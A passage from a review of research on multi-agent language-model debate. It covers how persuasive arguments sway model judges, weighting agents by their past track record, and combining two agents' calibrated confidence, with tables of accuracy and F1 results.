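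Judges generally did best when each side had 90 to 120 words. Shorter answers may have lacked the detail needed to tell them apart, while longer ones gave the persuasive side more room to argue. The judges' stated confidence was usually lower when they were wrong, but in Phi-4, one of the two largest models, it stayed fairly high.

The experiment shows that forceful arguments can persuade models of false claims, but it can't show how much of the effect comes from confidence. The persuasive copy could use emotional language as well as certainty, and the truthful copy wasn't allowed to argue back. Having both sides argue equally hard, or changing only the expressed certainty, would separate these causes.

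### Weighting by track record

A team can judge its members by how often they have been right before instead of by their stated confidence. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this for teams of three agents in *Remember and Reweight*. Each agent has a memory of earlier debates, including what every member said and whether it was right. During a new debate, the agent retrieves similar cases and uses them to estimate each member's reliability, giving more weight to cases where that member's answer resembled its current one.

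For example, an agent might retrieve three past cases in which a colleague's answers had similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to the colleague's current answer. If the colleague was right only in the first, its reliability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7), or 0.375. The system labels the current answer "high confidence" if this number is above 0.55 and "low confidence" if it is below 0.45, and adds no label in between. The agents also see the retrieved cases. When the team largely agrees, the system favors varied ones, since the agreement might be a shared mistake.

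The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions covering mathematics, economics, engineering and common misconceptions:

| Model | Ordinary debate | Reliability labels only | Labels and past cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 78.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.4% | 48.4% | 50.5% |

The labels alone added between 0 and 1.1 points. They helped more when combined with the past cases, where removing the labels lowered performance by between 1.2 and 2.6 points.

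The full method helped most when the team started out wrong. On economics questions where most of the Qwen2.5 agents were initially wrong, it raised final accuracy from 18% to 29%. On engineering questions of the same kind, agents with the right answer gave it up 41% of the time without the labels and 26% with them. The labels made agents less likely to give in to a wrong majority, but most of these debates still ended in the wrong answer.

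This approach requires information on how earlier debates turned out, either from known answers or from a reliable automatic check. Jin and colleagues warn that a memory full of mistaken cases could strengthen an error. They also kept the memory fixed during testing, so it might become less useful as the questions change.

*Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses track records to combine written scientific answers, which are hard to put to a vote. Language models grade each member's past answers in each field. Another model then reads the members' new answers alongside their average grades and writes a combined one. On questions from nine fields, the combined answers scored 13% higher than those of single models on average. They beat the best single model in eight fields, but in biology they scored below eight of the nine single models.

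### Combining two agents' confidence

A team that acts on its answer also needs to know how confident to be in it. Most debate methods report one agent's confidence, which doesn't reflect whether the other agent agreed. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) studied how to combine the confidence of two agents that answer alone, read each other's reasoning once and answer again.

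Before combining answers, their method recalibrates each agent's confidence using questions with known answers. An agent may then replace its first answer with its second only if its log-odds have risen by more than a threshold, which the researchers also fit to past questions. This is sensible because models tend to become more confident while arguing, even without new evidence, and a fitted threshold can allow for the usual rise.

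The method then combines the two remaining answers. If they agree, it adds their log-odds. If they disagree, it takes the more confident answer and subtracts the other answer's log-odds from that answer's. For example, if one agent is 80% confident and the other 70%, the team's confidence is 90% when they agree and 63% when they disagree.

These figures are right only if the agents' errors are independent, which is unlikely for models that have just read each other's reasoning. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the result by a discount between 0 and 1, also fitted to past questions. They tested 30 pairs of models with several versions of the method, which gave 120 settings. The best discount was below 1 in 118 of them, with a median of 0.65.

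With that discount, the 90% in the example falls to 81%, so the agreement of a second agent that is 70% confident adds only one percentage point to the 80% the first agent reported alone. The discount doesn't change the team's answer, but it roughly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy. When confidence came from token probabilities, for example, the gap fell from 10.0 to 5.5 points.

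The combined confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than either agent's confidence did after an ordinary debate. Combining the first answers without a debate worked significantly worse, as did using the threshold without combining.

Accuracy improved less consistently. The next table shows the change in F1, a measure similar to accuracy, in percentage points compared with the better agent working alone. The last row uses the agents' stated confidence.

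| Method | Yes-or-no reading questions | Stance of a text (VAST) | Stance of a text (EZStance) | Hate speech | College-level knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always debate | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| Debate only after disagreement | −0.2 | −2.2 | −0.6 | +4.8 | +3.1 |
| Threshold and combined confidence | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 | +3.4 | +3.4 |

Unrestricted debate helped on the knowledge questions but hurt on all the other tasks. Judging whether a text supports a policy or counts as hate speech leaves more room for interpretation, so a model may be easier to talk out of a right answer. The threshold prevented most of this damage. Debating less often also prevented much of it, and did best on hate speech. For these pairs, combining confidence mainly helped identify which answers to trust, rather than producing more right answers.
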